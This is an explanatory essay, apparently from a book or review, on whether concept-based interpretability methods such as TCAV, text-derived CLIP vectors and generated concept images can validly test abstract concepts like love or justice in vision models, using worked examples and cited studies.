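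People thus often accept a model's abstract labels, but this doesn't show how the model arrived at them. A model might label a picture of someone sitting alone "solitude" because the two often go together in text. Hsu, Mao and colleagues (2025) used such connections in *What Makes a Maze Look Like a Maze?*, where a language model first breaks an abstract concept into more concrete parts and a vision-language model then looks for those parts in the picture. This makes the intermediate steps explicit, whereas Ding and colleagues had to reconstruct them from CLIP's activations.

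Conventional symbols can also affect what a model does. Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a multimodal model operating a computer from screenshots, to choose the most urgent task from a list. It correctly chose to fix a security flaw when the list contained only text. When the researchers put a red icon beside a routine task, it chose that task instead, reasoning that red meant high priority. This is a single constructed example, but it shows a model acting on an abstract concept, urgency, that it inferred from a colour.

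### Adding an abstract concept to a model

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used a method closer to TCAV to look for abstract concepts. They computed a vector for each concept by averaging the difference in activations between pictures with and without it over 100 pairs, much as a user can compute a concept activation vector from two averages. They then added the vector to a model's activations while it answered a question, and checked whether the answer mentioned the concept. They tested objects, visual styles, emotions and 20 abstract concepts, such as justice and danger.

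The table gives averages over six models. Success is the share of answers that mentioned the concept when the researchers added the vector at the best layer. Similarity measures how close the answers were in meaning to the concept. Spread is near 0 if the vector works at only a few layers and near 1 if it works equally well at all of them.

| Kind of concept | Success | Similarity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
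| Object | 0.587 | 0.408 | 0.071 |
| Visual style | 0.257 | 0.485 | 0.338 |
| Emotion | 0.754 | 0.585 | 0.341 |
| Abstract concept | 0.253 | 0.329 | 0.429 |

The high success rate for emotions is relevant to Kim's example of love. Emotions are abstract in that nobody can see the feeling itself, but pictures can still provide a vector that makes a model name the emotion. Abstract concepts such as justice did worse on both measures, although their success rate was almost the same as that of visual styles.

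In the two Gemma models, whose layers the researchers examined most closely, vectors for abstract concepts usually worked best near the end of the network, and vectors for emotions worked best in the middle. In CLIP, most of the traced flow was in the early and middle layers. These findings are compatible because a feature for red can contribute to "angry" long before any layer represents anger. A high TCAV score at an early layer may therefore reflect simpler features that contribute to an abstract concept, and a later layer is a better place to look for the concept itself.

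Deng and colleagues conclude from the weak effects that models lack dedicated directions for abstract concepts and instead spread these concepts across many layers. They acknowledge that a single direction may not fully capture highly abstract concepts. The choice of pictures may also explain the weak effects. If the photographs for "justice" mostly show courtrooms, adding the vector could make a model mention a courtroom, and that answer would count as a failure even if the model does have a direction for justice.

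## What does a test measure when pictures stand in for an abstract concept?

A vector built from photographs of courtrooms may represent courtrooms rather than justice. The first TCAV paper contains a milder case of this problem. Kim and colleagues built a vector for "CEO" from ImageNet pictures. To check the vector, they sorted new pictures of stripes by how closely the pictures' activations aligned with it. The three closest pictures all showed pinstripes, which the researchers thought might relate to the ties or suits a CEO may wear. They also sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", and the three closest all showed women in neckties.

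Kim and colleagues presented these results as evidence that the vectors matched the intended concepts. But pinstripes fit "business suit" at least as well as "CEO". A photograph rarely shows that someone runs a company, so the vector probably relied on proxies, perceivable things that stand in for a concept. A better check would sort photographs of chief executives in T-shirts and bank clerks in suits. The executives should come first if the vector represents "CEO", and the clerks if it represents "business suit". It also helps to view pictures from many parts of the ranking, because the extremes can give a one-sided impression. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) pass on this earlier advice in *Probing the Probes*.

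### Hearts and embraces

The user's choice of proxies, and how many pictures of each to include, can decide the result. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 if a picture contains a heart shape and 0 if not, and the second does the same for an embrace. Random pictures contain neither, so their activations average (0, 0). The score for the class under study, "greeting card", has the gradient (1, −0.5) for every picture in the class. Hearts therefore raise the score and embraces lower it, perhaps because most embraces in the training pictures were in wedding photographs.

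Two users each collect 50 pictures for "love". The first user's 30 hearts and 20 embraces average (0.6, 0.4). The concept vector is the difference between this average and that of the random pictures, which is zero, so the vector is also (0.6, 0.4). The conceptual sensitivity is S = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second user's 10 hearts and 40 embraces give the vector (0.2, 0.8) and S = 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. Scaling the vectors to length 1 would not change either sign.

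| Hearts | Embraces | Vector | S | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 20 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | 1 |
| 17 | 33 | (0.34, 0.66) | 0.01 | 1 |
| 16 | 34 | (0.32, 0.68) | −0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |

The first user concludes that love raises the greeting-card score in every picture, and the second concludes that love lowers it in every picture. Near the turning point, replacing one heart with an embrace moves the TCAV score from 1 to 0. In a real network, the gradient differs between pictures, so the score would usually change more gradually.

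Both results pass the significance test. In practice, random pictures do not average exactly zero, so suppose the average of each random set lies within 0.05 of zero on both axes. Then S stays between 0.325 and 0.475 for the first user and between −0.275 and −0.125 for the second. The sign never changes, so in every run the first user gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0, the two scores farthest from 0.5. Even 500 runs would not reveal the problem, because each run uses new random pictures but the same 50 pictures of love.

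Li introduces the significance test because bad datasets can produce misleading explanations, but the test only guards against results that depend on the random pictures.

The test may also be too lenient. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried it on pairs chosen because they seemed unrelated, such as colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". The t-test found a significant effect at every layer. They propose a different test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels of the example pictures and checks whether the vector from the true labels has a larger effect than the vectors from shuffled labels. After correction for multiple tests, it gave no false positives. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know that the network ignores the colour of aprons, but a test that finds an effect for every pair is of little use. Shuffling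 the labels still would not help with an abstract concept such as love, because it can only show whether the user's pictures differ from the others in some way that matters to the network.

### Would more pictures help?

Li's view that abstract concepts need more data is correct about one source of error, sampling noise. A small concept set may contain an unusual mix of pictures by chance, and a larger set from the same source makes this less likely. Suppose hearts make up 60% of the love pictures in the first user's source and 20% in the second's. With 50 pictures each, the two users would estimate S as 0.4 and −0.2, with standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.08. With 5,000 pictures each, both standard errors would fall to about 0.01, but the estimates would still contradict each other because the sources contain different shares of hearts.

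In Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis, if the concept pictures stay fixed, the vector's direction approaches a limit as the number of random pictures grows. For the two users, the limits would be the directions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). More random pictures bring each vector closer to its own limit, but the limits remain different.

More pictures help in a different way if they add variety. A larger set for love could include letters, wedding rings and parents with children. The user would have to decide how many of each to include, and the example shows how much this can matter. A set for "banana" also mixes different scenes, but every picture in it contains a banana. No visible thing appears in every picture of love, so the right mix isn't obvious. Elsewhere in the chapter, Li advises users to make sure a concept is distinct and well-defined. For abstract concepts, this is probably better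 advice than collecting more data.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they cannot observe intelligence or shyness directly either. They distinguish a test's reliability (how consistent its results are) from its construct validity (how well it measures what it is supposed to measure). An intelligence test made up only of vocabulary questions might give a person the same score every week and still mainly measure schooling. TCAV's significance test checks a form of reliability, but for an abstract concept the user also needs evidence of construct validity.

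One way to get such evidence is to measure the same thing in several independent ways and see whether the results agree. For TCAV, this means having several people collect concept sets separately, from different sources, and computing a score for each set. In the example, this would reveal the contradiction between the two users, whose TCAV scores are 1 and 0. Comparing only the vectors might miss it. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two love vectors have a similarity of 0.74, which looks like fairly good agreement.

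The user can also split a concept set by what the pictures show and test each group separately. A set of only hearts scores 1 and a set of only embraces scores 0. These two scores are much more informative than the score of any mixture.

A valid test should also distinguish a concept from related ones, so a vector for love should differ from vectors for friendship, weddings and the colour red. Kim and colleagues describe a variant of TCAV for closely related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, in which the user trains the classifier to separate the two concept sets from each other instead of from random pictures. But this can make two users' concept sets agree for the wrong reason. Suppose both users compare love with a friendship set of 50 embraces, which averages (0, 1). Their vectors become (0.6, −0.6) and (0.2, −0.2), which point in the same direction and both give a TCAV score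 of 1, but that direction stands for "a heart and not an embrace". Agreement between concept sets is therefore more convincing when the sets use different proxies.

As a related check, Nicolson and colleagues recommend verifying that vectors relate to each other as one would expect from the concepts. Their vectors for opposite features of skin lesions were often unusually similar, and so failed this check.

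### The same checks on everyday objects

Concrete concepts can fail these checks too. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Fong and colleagues (2022) studied a network that classifies scenes. They took 32 concepts, such as ceilings, boxes and bags, that were fairly common in two labelled photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and built one vector for each concept from each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own collections, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table).

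The layer has 512 activations, so two random directions in its activation space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The two vectors for "ceiling" had a similarity of 0.267. The two for "bag" (0.006) and the two for "rock" (−0.024) were no more alike than random directions.

If a concept leaves many traces in the activations, two vectors can both detect it well and still have little in common. One vector for "bag" might rely on straps and handles, and another on the people who carry bags. Either vector may be good enough for finding bags, but in TCAV, S depends on the vector's direction, so two unrelated vectors can easily give different scores.

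Pascal's pictures of bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Such differences affected other explanation methods as well. One simpler method predicts the network's output from the concept labels. With Pascal's pictures, "dog" was among the main concepts that explained the class "cornfield", but with ADE20k's it was not. The choice of photographs is likely to matter at least as much for love as for bags and rocks, because for love the users also have to choose what to photograph.

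Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how hard it was to learn each concept from a network's activations. They used a version of average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks pictures that contain something above pictures that don't. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers often use those concepts to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. In one explanation, the five most important concepts for "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

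If bathtubs are harder to learn than bathrooms, the vector for "bathtub" may partly represent bathrooms. This is a problem if the explanation is supposed to mean that the network first recognises a bathtub and then concludes that the room is a bathroom. Similarly, "justice" is probably harder to learn than "courtroom", so a test of whether justice affects the courtroom score may largely measure how courtrooms affect it.

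The abstract of the paper's first version recommends using only "visually salient" concepts, while the later version recommends concepts that are "more learnable than the target classes". These requirements differ because a network can easily learn things that people don't notice, such as patients' race in chest X-rays, which isn't salient to radiologists. Learnability is more relevant for testing a model, but a model can also easily learn a proxy. Heart shapes used to represent love would meet the requirement even if they represented it poorly.

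### What a vector learns without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can perform using only proxies. They first trained a probe to recognise horses from a network's activations, using 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on other pictures without horses until it had mistaken 50 of them for pictures of horses. They trained a second probe with these 50 pictures in place of the horse pictures. The second probe had no horse pictures among its positive examples, so it could learn only features associated with horses.

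The researchers repeated this for 148 kinds of object. On new pictures, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy, and the ones trained on mistakes averaged 74%. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of what an ordinary vector for "horse" represents is therefore probably not the horse itself.

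The ordinary classifiers also separated their training pictures perfectly for all 148 objects, because the layer has far more activations than there were pictures. So a user learns almost nothing from finding a perfect boundary between love pictures and random ones. Accuracy on new pictures is more informative, but this experiment shows that it can be high without a good vector.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it helps to predict a concept but is not causally necessary for it. A saddle is spurious for "horse", but the horse's body is not. For love, every visible feature is spurious, since people can love each other without embracing, smiling or drawing hearts. Like the set of mistaken horses, a concept set for love can therefore show many things that go with the concept, but not the concept itself. One kind of measure that the researchers propose for checking a vector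 also can't be used for love, because it requires an outline of the object in each picture.

A proxy can get a high score even when it has no effect on the model. Nicolson and colleagues generated simple images of shapes in various colours and textures, and trained networks on them. One class was "striped triangles". When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores at several layers. In another version of the images, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. "Red" then also had a high score, although the network probably did not rely on colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. The vector for "red" had become entangled with the one for "triangle". In a third version, red and triangles only occurred together, and their vectors were nearly as similar as two vectors for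 the same concept.

The researchers could tell that the high score for "red" was misleading because they had defined the class themselves. A user who gets a high score for "love" has no such definition to check the score against.

### Why there is no answer key

To check whether a TCAV score is right, researchers need ground truth, an independent measure of how much the model depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues approximated this with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a word written at the bottom. In one version the word always named the class, so a network could learn to use the caption, the picture, or both. In other versions, the researchers replaced some of the captions with random words. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions, and then tested them on pictures without captions. If a network still did well, it must have been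 using the picture.

The TCAV scores agreed well with these results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture concept had the higher TCAV score. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption, and the picture concept's score was higher in networks that were more accurate on pictures without captions.

The experiment worked because the researchers could remove either concept. They could delete the caption and leave the cab, or scramble everything except the caption. Pfau and colleagues used the same approach with two other visible properties, the contrast of tissue images and the texture of clothes, and compared a network's output before and after changing the property.

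Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this approach into a definition. For a concept C, an image I and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

The first term is the average output when someone adds the concept to the images, and the second is the average when someone removes it. The symbol "do" means that a person changes the concept and leaves everything else as it was. Comparing images that already contain the concept with images that don't would mix the concept's effect with the effects of other differences between the images.

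Goyal, Been Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with images of a single coloured bar. They had a network decide whether the bar was horizontal or vertical, and varied how closely colour correlated with direction. Because they drew the bars themselves, they could change the colour alone and measure its exact effect.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Causal effect of colour | TCAV score for colour |
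|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.0 |

The network ignored colour in the first two cases, but TCAV gave it a high score. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused these high scores. TCAV's way of counting may have contributed, since it ignores the size of each sensitivity. For the same reason, the score of 1.0 in the last row does not contradict the effect of 0.58.

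The edit is harder to make in real photographs. To find the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors, Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. They approximate such edits with a model that generates images. However good that model is, the user first has to know what the edited picture should look like.

It is unclear what to edit in a photograph to test the effect of love. In the invented wedding photographs, posture was the only visible evidence of love, and 56% of the loving couples embraced, compared with 24% of the others. If a classifier's output depends only on whether a couple embraces, and an embrace raises it by 0.5, then the effect of love depends on what we hold fixed. If we could make couples love each other, and love caused the difference in posture, the average output would rise by 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16.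 If we kept everyone's posture the same, the output would not change. Nobody can run the first experiment, and the second is unnecessary because the pictures would be identical. The same problem arises when we try to test the effect of changing a verdict from fair to unfair with a photograph of a courtroom.

Researchers can edit the hearts or embraces in a picture and measure the effect, which can provide ground truth for each proxy, but no edit would show how much of each belongs in the abstract concept.

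### What a null result can mean

A null result, in which the score does not differ significantly from 0.5, is even harder to interpret than a positive one. It can have any of these causes:

1. The layer holds no usable information about the concept.
2. The layer holds the information, but not in a single direction. In the clothing images, changing the texture moved the activations in different directions for different pictures. At the layers that Pfau and colleagues list, the best single direction reproduced only 24 to 44% of the change. Their method detected the effect on individual pictures well at two layers and gave null results at the others.
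3. The layer encodes the concept, but the class score doesn't depend on it.
4. The class score depends on the concept, but in opposite ways in different pictures, so that about half of the sensitivities are positive.
5. The concept set contains proxies with opposite effects. With 20 hearts and 40 embraces, the vector is (1/3, 2/3) and S = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Small differences between the random sets then make S positive in some runs and negative in others, so the scores average about 0.5. The network is sensitive to both hearts and embraces, but the test finds nothing.
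6. The concept set is too small or too noisy to give a stable vector.
7. The concept pictures differ too much from the ones the network was trained on. Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the last layer of the scene classifier on other collections to reproduce its original predictions. It managed this for only 75.7% of the pictures in ADE20k and 63.7% of those in Pascal. Drawings of hearts would probably be further still from photographs of scenes.

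Only the first and third causes mean that the class score does not use the concept at this layer. The probe's accuracy on new pictures helps to narrow down the cause. Accuracy near chance may mean that the layer does not encode the concept in a form that a linear classifier can detect or, for an abstract concept, that the pictures have too little in common. High accuracy means that the layer encodes something the concept pictures share, and the null result applies to that shared feature. A user who gets a null result for "loyalty" therefore has little reason to conclude that the model ignores loyalty.

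Testing each proxy separately can reveal the fifth cause, and repeating the test at several layers can help with the second.

### When the model relies on the same proxy

A good reply to much of this criticism is that an image model can respond only to what is in the pixels. If it treats hearts and embraces as signs of love, its concept of love can consist only of those signs, and pictures of them are a faithful way to test for it. CLIP has metonymic circuits of this kind, in which features such as fire contribute to the score for "angry". The proxy may also be what matters in practice. If a bank's software favours people in suits, the bank should know this, whether the user called the concept "suit" or "CEO".

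A test with proxies can give a true result about the proxies, as the reply claims. But the reply also depends on the model relying on the same proxies as the user, which a high score for "love" cannot establish. In the example of the red triangles, the score for "red" was high even though the network probably ignored colour. The user needs separate evidence, for instance from removing the hearts from some pictures and checking how the output changes.

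The model must also treat the proxies as signs of one thing. In the greeting-card example it does not, since hearts raise the class score and embraces lower it. Suppose instead that the network combines hearts and embraces into a single feature that raises the class score, with a gradient of (0.7, 0.3). The first user's set then gives S = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and the second user's gives S = 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38. Hearts alone and embraces alone also give positive values, so every mix has a TCAV score of 1. When several proxies that look nothing alike all have the same effect, that is some evidence that the network connects them. It is not conclusive, because the results would be the same if hearts and embraces each raised the class score separately.

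Even a model that combines hearts and embraces may have learned something much narrower or broader than love. Footballers embrace after a goal, and some playing cards have hearts on them. For such pictures, "hearts and embraces" would still be an accurate name for the vector, but "love" would be wrong. It is therefore safest to name the proxies when reporting the result. Other people can check the claim "heart shapes raise the greeting-card score and embraces lower it" by editing pictures, whereas "love raises the greeting-card score" depends on which 50 pictures the user happened to collect.

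## Can words or generated images replace missing examples?

CLIP maps images and text into a shared space, so a user who can't photograph love can use the vector for the phrase "a photo of love" instead. Most image classifiers weren't trained on text, though, and their activations form a different space. To test such a classifier, the user first has to map the phrase's vector into the classifier's activation space.

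### Mapping a classifier into CLIP's space

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) does this with linear regression. Let f(x) be the classifier's activations for picture x, and g(x) the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces for the same picture. The researchers ran the ImageNet training pictures through both models and found the matrix W and vector b that minimise the average of

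‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖².

The user does this once per classifier. To get a vector t for "red food", the researchers put the phrase into several templates, such as "a photo of red food", and averaged the vectors from CLIP's text encoder. A picture's score for the concept is the cosine similarity between t and the mapped activations, Wᵀf(x) + b.

The comparison takes place in CLIP's space, but the map also gives a direction in the classifier's own activations. Since

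t · (Wᵀf(x) + b) = (Wt) · f(x) + t · b,

the dot product rises fastest when the activations move along Wt. A user could therefore put Wt in place of the concept activation vector in TCAV, with no concept pictures at all.

The scores worked well for many visible concepts. Vision transformers trained without labels could sort ImageNet pictures into 17 broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. For 28 labelled attributes in another collection, the scores from a ResNet-50 had an average AUC of 0.8. Most models did barely better than chance at recognising digits, probably because digits matter little for classifying ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues also tested colours, shapes, textures and settings such as "in a tree", but no concepts that are abstract in the way love is.

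### Copying CLIP's scores

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, train a separate vector for each concept. They take a pool R of about 1,000 pictures, half of which CLIP matches most closely with the phrase and half least closely. They then adjust the vector v until its similarity to the classifier's activations reproduces CLIP's scores, by minimising the average over R of

(cos(v, f(x)) − cos(t, g(x)))².

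The two kinds of similarity have different ranges, so the researchers rescale each CLIP score a to

a′ = σ_f × (a − μ_CLIP)/σ_CLIP + μ_f.

Here μ_CLIP and σ_CLIP are the mean and standard deviation of CLIP's scores, and μ_f and σ_f are the same statistics for the similarities between pictures in the classifier's space. If CLIP's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the classifier's similarities average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a CLIP score of 0.24 becomes 0.70.

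The main test used 468 concepts from Broden, all of which Huang and colleagues describe as visual. They measured how often a vector correctly separated new pictures with the concept from those without it. The figures are for ResNet-18, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary concept activation vector | 68.9% |
| Text-To-Concept | 70.0% |
| LG-CAV without rescaling | 67.2% |
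| LG-CAV with rescaling | 74.9% |
| Full LG-CAV | 77.5% |

This is good evidence that text helps when pictures are scarce, but it doesn't show that text can replace them, because every LG-CAV in the table also learned from 10 pictures with the concept and 10 without. The full version used the pictures with the concept again to weight the pool.

Huang and colleagues trained vectors for 40 ImageNet classes without concept pictures, using descriptions such as "a python animal with a small triangular head". For each description, they took the 50 test pictures that CLIP rated as the best matches and checked how many were in the vector's top 100. On ResNet-18 the vectors found 76% of them, compared with 5% for random vectors. This shows that the vectors closely reproduced CLIP's choices. A person could check those choices for a python's head by looking at the pictures, but a high score for love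 would mean only that the classifier's vector and CLIP match similar pictures to the word.

Another measure in the LG-CAV paper scores a vector higher when it points in the same direction as the gradient of a class whose name is similar to the concept's. This assumes that the classifier uses the concept to recognize that class, which is part of what a TCAV user wants to find out. LG-CAV raised this score about fourfold on ResNet-18, but even an accurate vector should score low if the classifier ignores the concept.

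### Whose hearts and embraces?

The title of the LG-CAV paper refers to training "any concept activation vector", and Kim and colleagues similarly promised that their method would adapt to any concept. A user can type any phrase and get a vector, but its contents depend on the pictures that CLIP learned to match with that phrase.

In the greeting-card classifier, the layer has one activation for hearts and one for embraces, and the gradient of the class score is (1, −0.5). Suppose the pool has pictures of hearts at (1, 0) and embraces at (0, 1), with rescaled scores for "love" of 0.8 for hearts and 0.6 for embraces. The vector (0.8, 0.6) reproduces these scores exactly. It gives S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 and a TCAV score of 1.

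Suppose another vision-language model learned from captions that more often paired "love" with embraces, and its scores give the vector (0.28, 0.96). Then S = 0.28 − 0.48 = −0.2, and the TCAV score is 0. The two models produce the same contradictory answers that two users got from their own collections of pictures. The mix of proxies now comes from captions, where the user can't easily inspect it.

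A text phrase draws on captions by many people, which are a broader sample of what "love" goes with than 50 pictures that one person chose. Using text also improves reliability, because everyone who uses the same model and phrase gets nearly the same vector. It improves construct validity less, because the features that CLIP's circuits connect with an abstract word can still be proxies, such as fire for "angry".

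The typed word also doesn't change what the classifier receives. A detector built from a phrase has the same 66% ceiling on the invented wedding photographs as one built from pictures. The phrase can only add information about which visible features people associate with love.

### The gap between texts and pictures

CLIP's shared space is less shared than the name suggests. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reported that its text vectors and image vectors lie in completely separate regions. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures this modality gap as the difference between the two averages:

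Δ = (average image vector) − (average text vector).

A search for pictures can still work despite a constant gap between text and picture vectors, because the gap changes every picture's score by about the same amount. The gap matters more when a user treats the text vector as a direction. Suppose the first coordinate represents hearts, all pictures have 1 as their second coordinate, and all texts have −1. The text "a heart" is then at (1, −1), which points towards hearts and equally away from pictures in general. Subtracting a neutral text such as "a photo", at (0, −1), leaves (1, 0), which represents hearts alone.

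Researchers disagree about what causes the gap, and the cause determines whether subtraction is enough for abstract words. *Mind the Gap* traces it to the two encoders' different starting positions, which training then preserves. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found a gap even in an idealised setting without the causes proposed earlier, and attributes it to the contrastive training itself, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. If contrastive training is the cause, the gap has little to do with what words mean.

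*UOT-Gap* (2026) instead links the gap to content that only one side has. Pictures show details that captions leave out, and captions can express abstractions that correspond to no particular part of a picture. If so, "love" may have a component with no counterpart among the image vectors, and subtracting an average would not remove it. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) casts doubt on this by analysing a model trained on two pictures with the same caption. The caption holds less information than the pictures, yet the loss is lowest when all three vectors coincide. Unequal information therefore doesn't have to produce a gap, though such a small case doesn't rule out that it contributes to the one in CLIP.

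In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sort the features of vision-language models into those that respond mainly to pictures, mainly to language, or to both. This offers a more direct way to look at the question. If the vector for "equality" consisted mostly of language features, a map fitted on pictures would have little basis for translating it, though the user would still get a direction because the arithmetic always produces one.

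### Descriptions with nothing to see

A phrase can match pictures well for reasons unrelated to what it describes. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, trained a language model to write descriptions that seven vision-language models would match closely with pictures of birds, flowers, pets, dogs, aircraft and cars. The reward was the average similarity between a description and the pictures of its class, minus a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text.

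In 33 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the model classified pictures more accurately with the new descriptions than with a standard set of 80 templates. Descriptions that gave no information about the class contributed considerably in 26 of those 33 cases, and sometimes accounted for almost all of the improvement. For SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, the language model ended up writing personal stories about a Chihuahua. Adding "Click to enlarge" to "a photo of a" and the breed's name raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs from 77.2% to 78.2%, but slightly lowered CLIP's.

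Informative descriptions were often not about appearance either, such as one describing the bobolink as a North American bird. Such non-visual facts were important in 15 of the 19 cases where informative descriptions clearly helped. CLIP's accuracy on flowers was 73.5% with non-visual descriptions, 66.9% with visual ones and 63.3% with the templates.

CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so "North American" can help only if the phrase has become associated with something visible, such as the kinds of birds that captions describe that way. An abstract word such as "loyal" may likewise be matched with dogs. The wording around the concept also matters, so a user who types "a photo that expresses loyalty" should compare the result with those for several paraphrases and for the same sentence about something unrelated.

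The details of these descriptions are somewhat uncertain because reinforcement learning can be unstable and because ChatGPT sorted the descriptions, agreeing with the researchers in 86 to 88% of the cases they checked. The differences between models are better established. CLIP classified flowers with 73.7% accuracy using descriptions tailored to it, but 69.8% using descriptions tailored to ALIGN, another vision-language model. Two such models can therefore respond differently to the same words, even for flowers, which are easy to photograph.

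### Inserting a giraffe

If a direction captures a concept, adding that direction to a model's activations might make the model respond as if the concept were present. *Concepts Are Distributions* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) tried this with objects in LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes in a picture as 576 visual tokens, one per patch. The study changed only the tokens covering an object, such as a truck, and checked whether the model's caption then named a different one, such as a giraffe. The main test used 150 pictures, and a further test used 300 with other kinds of object.

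| Change to the tokens | New object named, main test | New object named, further test |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all with the object's average activation | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Add a direction derived from text | 32.0% | 28.3% |
| Replace with tokens from a picture of the object | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Replace with random draws from a fitted distribution | 59.3% | 56.0% |

The fitted distribution is a Gaussian built from the average of the object's tokens and the four main directions in which they vary. A real giraffe covers many patches, and its neck, legs and coat produce different tokens, while copies of one vector are all identical. Removing an object was easier, and the text direction made the original object disappear from 54.7% of captions.

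The text direction did better than any other single vector, including real activations of the object, so the weakness comes from using one direction rather than from using text. TCAV also requires less of a direction than insertion does, because it measures only the effect of a tiny step. A direction can predict that effect correctly without producing anything that resembles a giraffe.

The experiment is evidence against treating a text vector as a full substitute for examples. The Gaussian needs pictures, but with only four per object it still succeeded in 56.0% of cases. A user can easily supply four pictures of giraffes. Bhattacharjee tested only objects, so the results don't show how well a direction for an abstract concept such as justice would work.

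### Concept sets made to order

Another way to use words is to have an image generator draw the concept set. The user then runs TCAV as usual, with generated pictures in place of photographs. A person can choose what to draw. For *CoProNN* (2024), an entomologist suggested the visible features that distinguish five kinds of wild bee, and the researchers turned them into prompts. More often, the user inserts the concept's name into a fixed prompt template.

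*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compares generated pictures with photographs for 41 textures, materials and objects. Three generators produced 200 pictures of each. For objects, the prompt template asked for a realistic photo of the object "shown clearly in action and in its natural setting". The vectors from generated pictures and from photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. Part of that similarity probably arises because both vectors were computed with the same negative pictures.

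The generated sets were also too uniform. Vectors from two random halves of a generated set were more alike than vectors from two halves of a set of photographs. A uniform set passes a significance test more easily, so a user could mistake this stability for quality. When the researchers edited a concept out of the class pictures, its importance score fell by 0.031 on average with vectors from photographs, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated pictures.

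One of the 41 concepts was "grandfather", tested on the class "tench", a fish. The generated pictures and the photographs agreed better than average, with a similarity of about 0.67 for all three generators. But being a grandfather, like being a daughter, is not visible in a picture. Both sets probably show old men, so they may agree only because both use old men as a proxy for grandfathers.

*Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* (Campi, De Santis and colleagues, 2025) found that generated pictures worked best for simple concepts such as textures, and that fine-tuning the generator on a few photographs gave promising results. According to the supplementary material, fine-tuning raised the similarity for "pen" from 0.32 to 0.93, but for "sphere" only from 0.40 to 0.48. A user who wanted to fine-tune the generator for love would still face the original problem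 of deciding which photographs to use.

### What generators draw for "freedom"

Image generators have depicted abstract words in different ways. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) describes an early system that connected freedom with American flags. *Text-to-Image Generation for Abstract Concepts* (2023) reports that generators often responded to an abstract word with distorted lettering, so the researchers had a language model choose something to draw, such as a person holding scales for "fairness". In the 2026 study of 150 Chinese words by Wang and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 repeatedly drew freedom as a bird in flight. A TCAV user who tested "freedom" with these images would be testing flags, letters or birds, depending on the generator.

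Newer image generators express abstract words better, but their pictures are not more varied. Of GPT-Image-2's pictures, 90.4% met the study's threshold for expressing the word, the highest rate of the six generators, but its pictures also varied least. For marriage, it repeatedly drew rings and hearts. The 90.4% figure is rough because it comes from an automatic judge whose scores correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.36.

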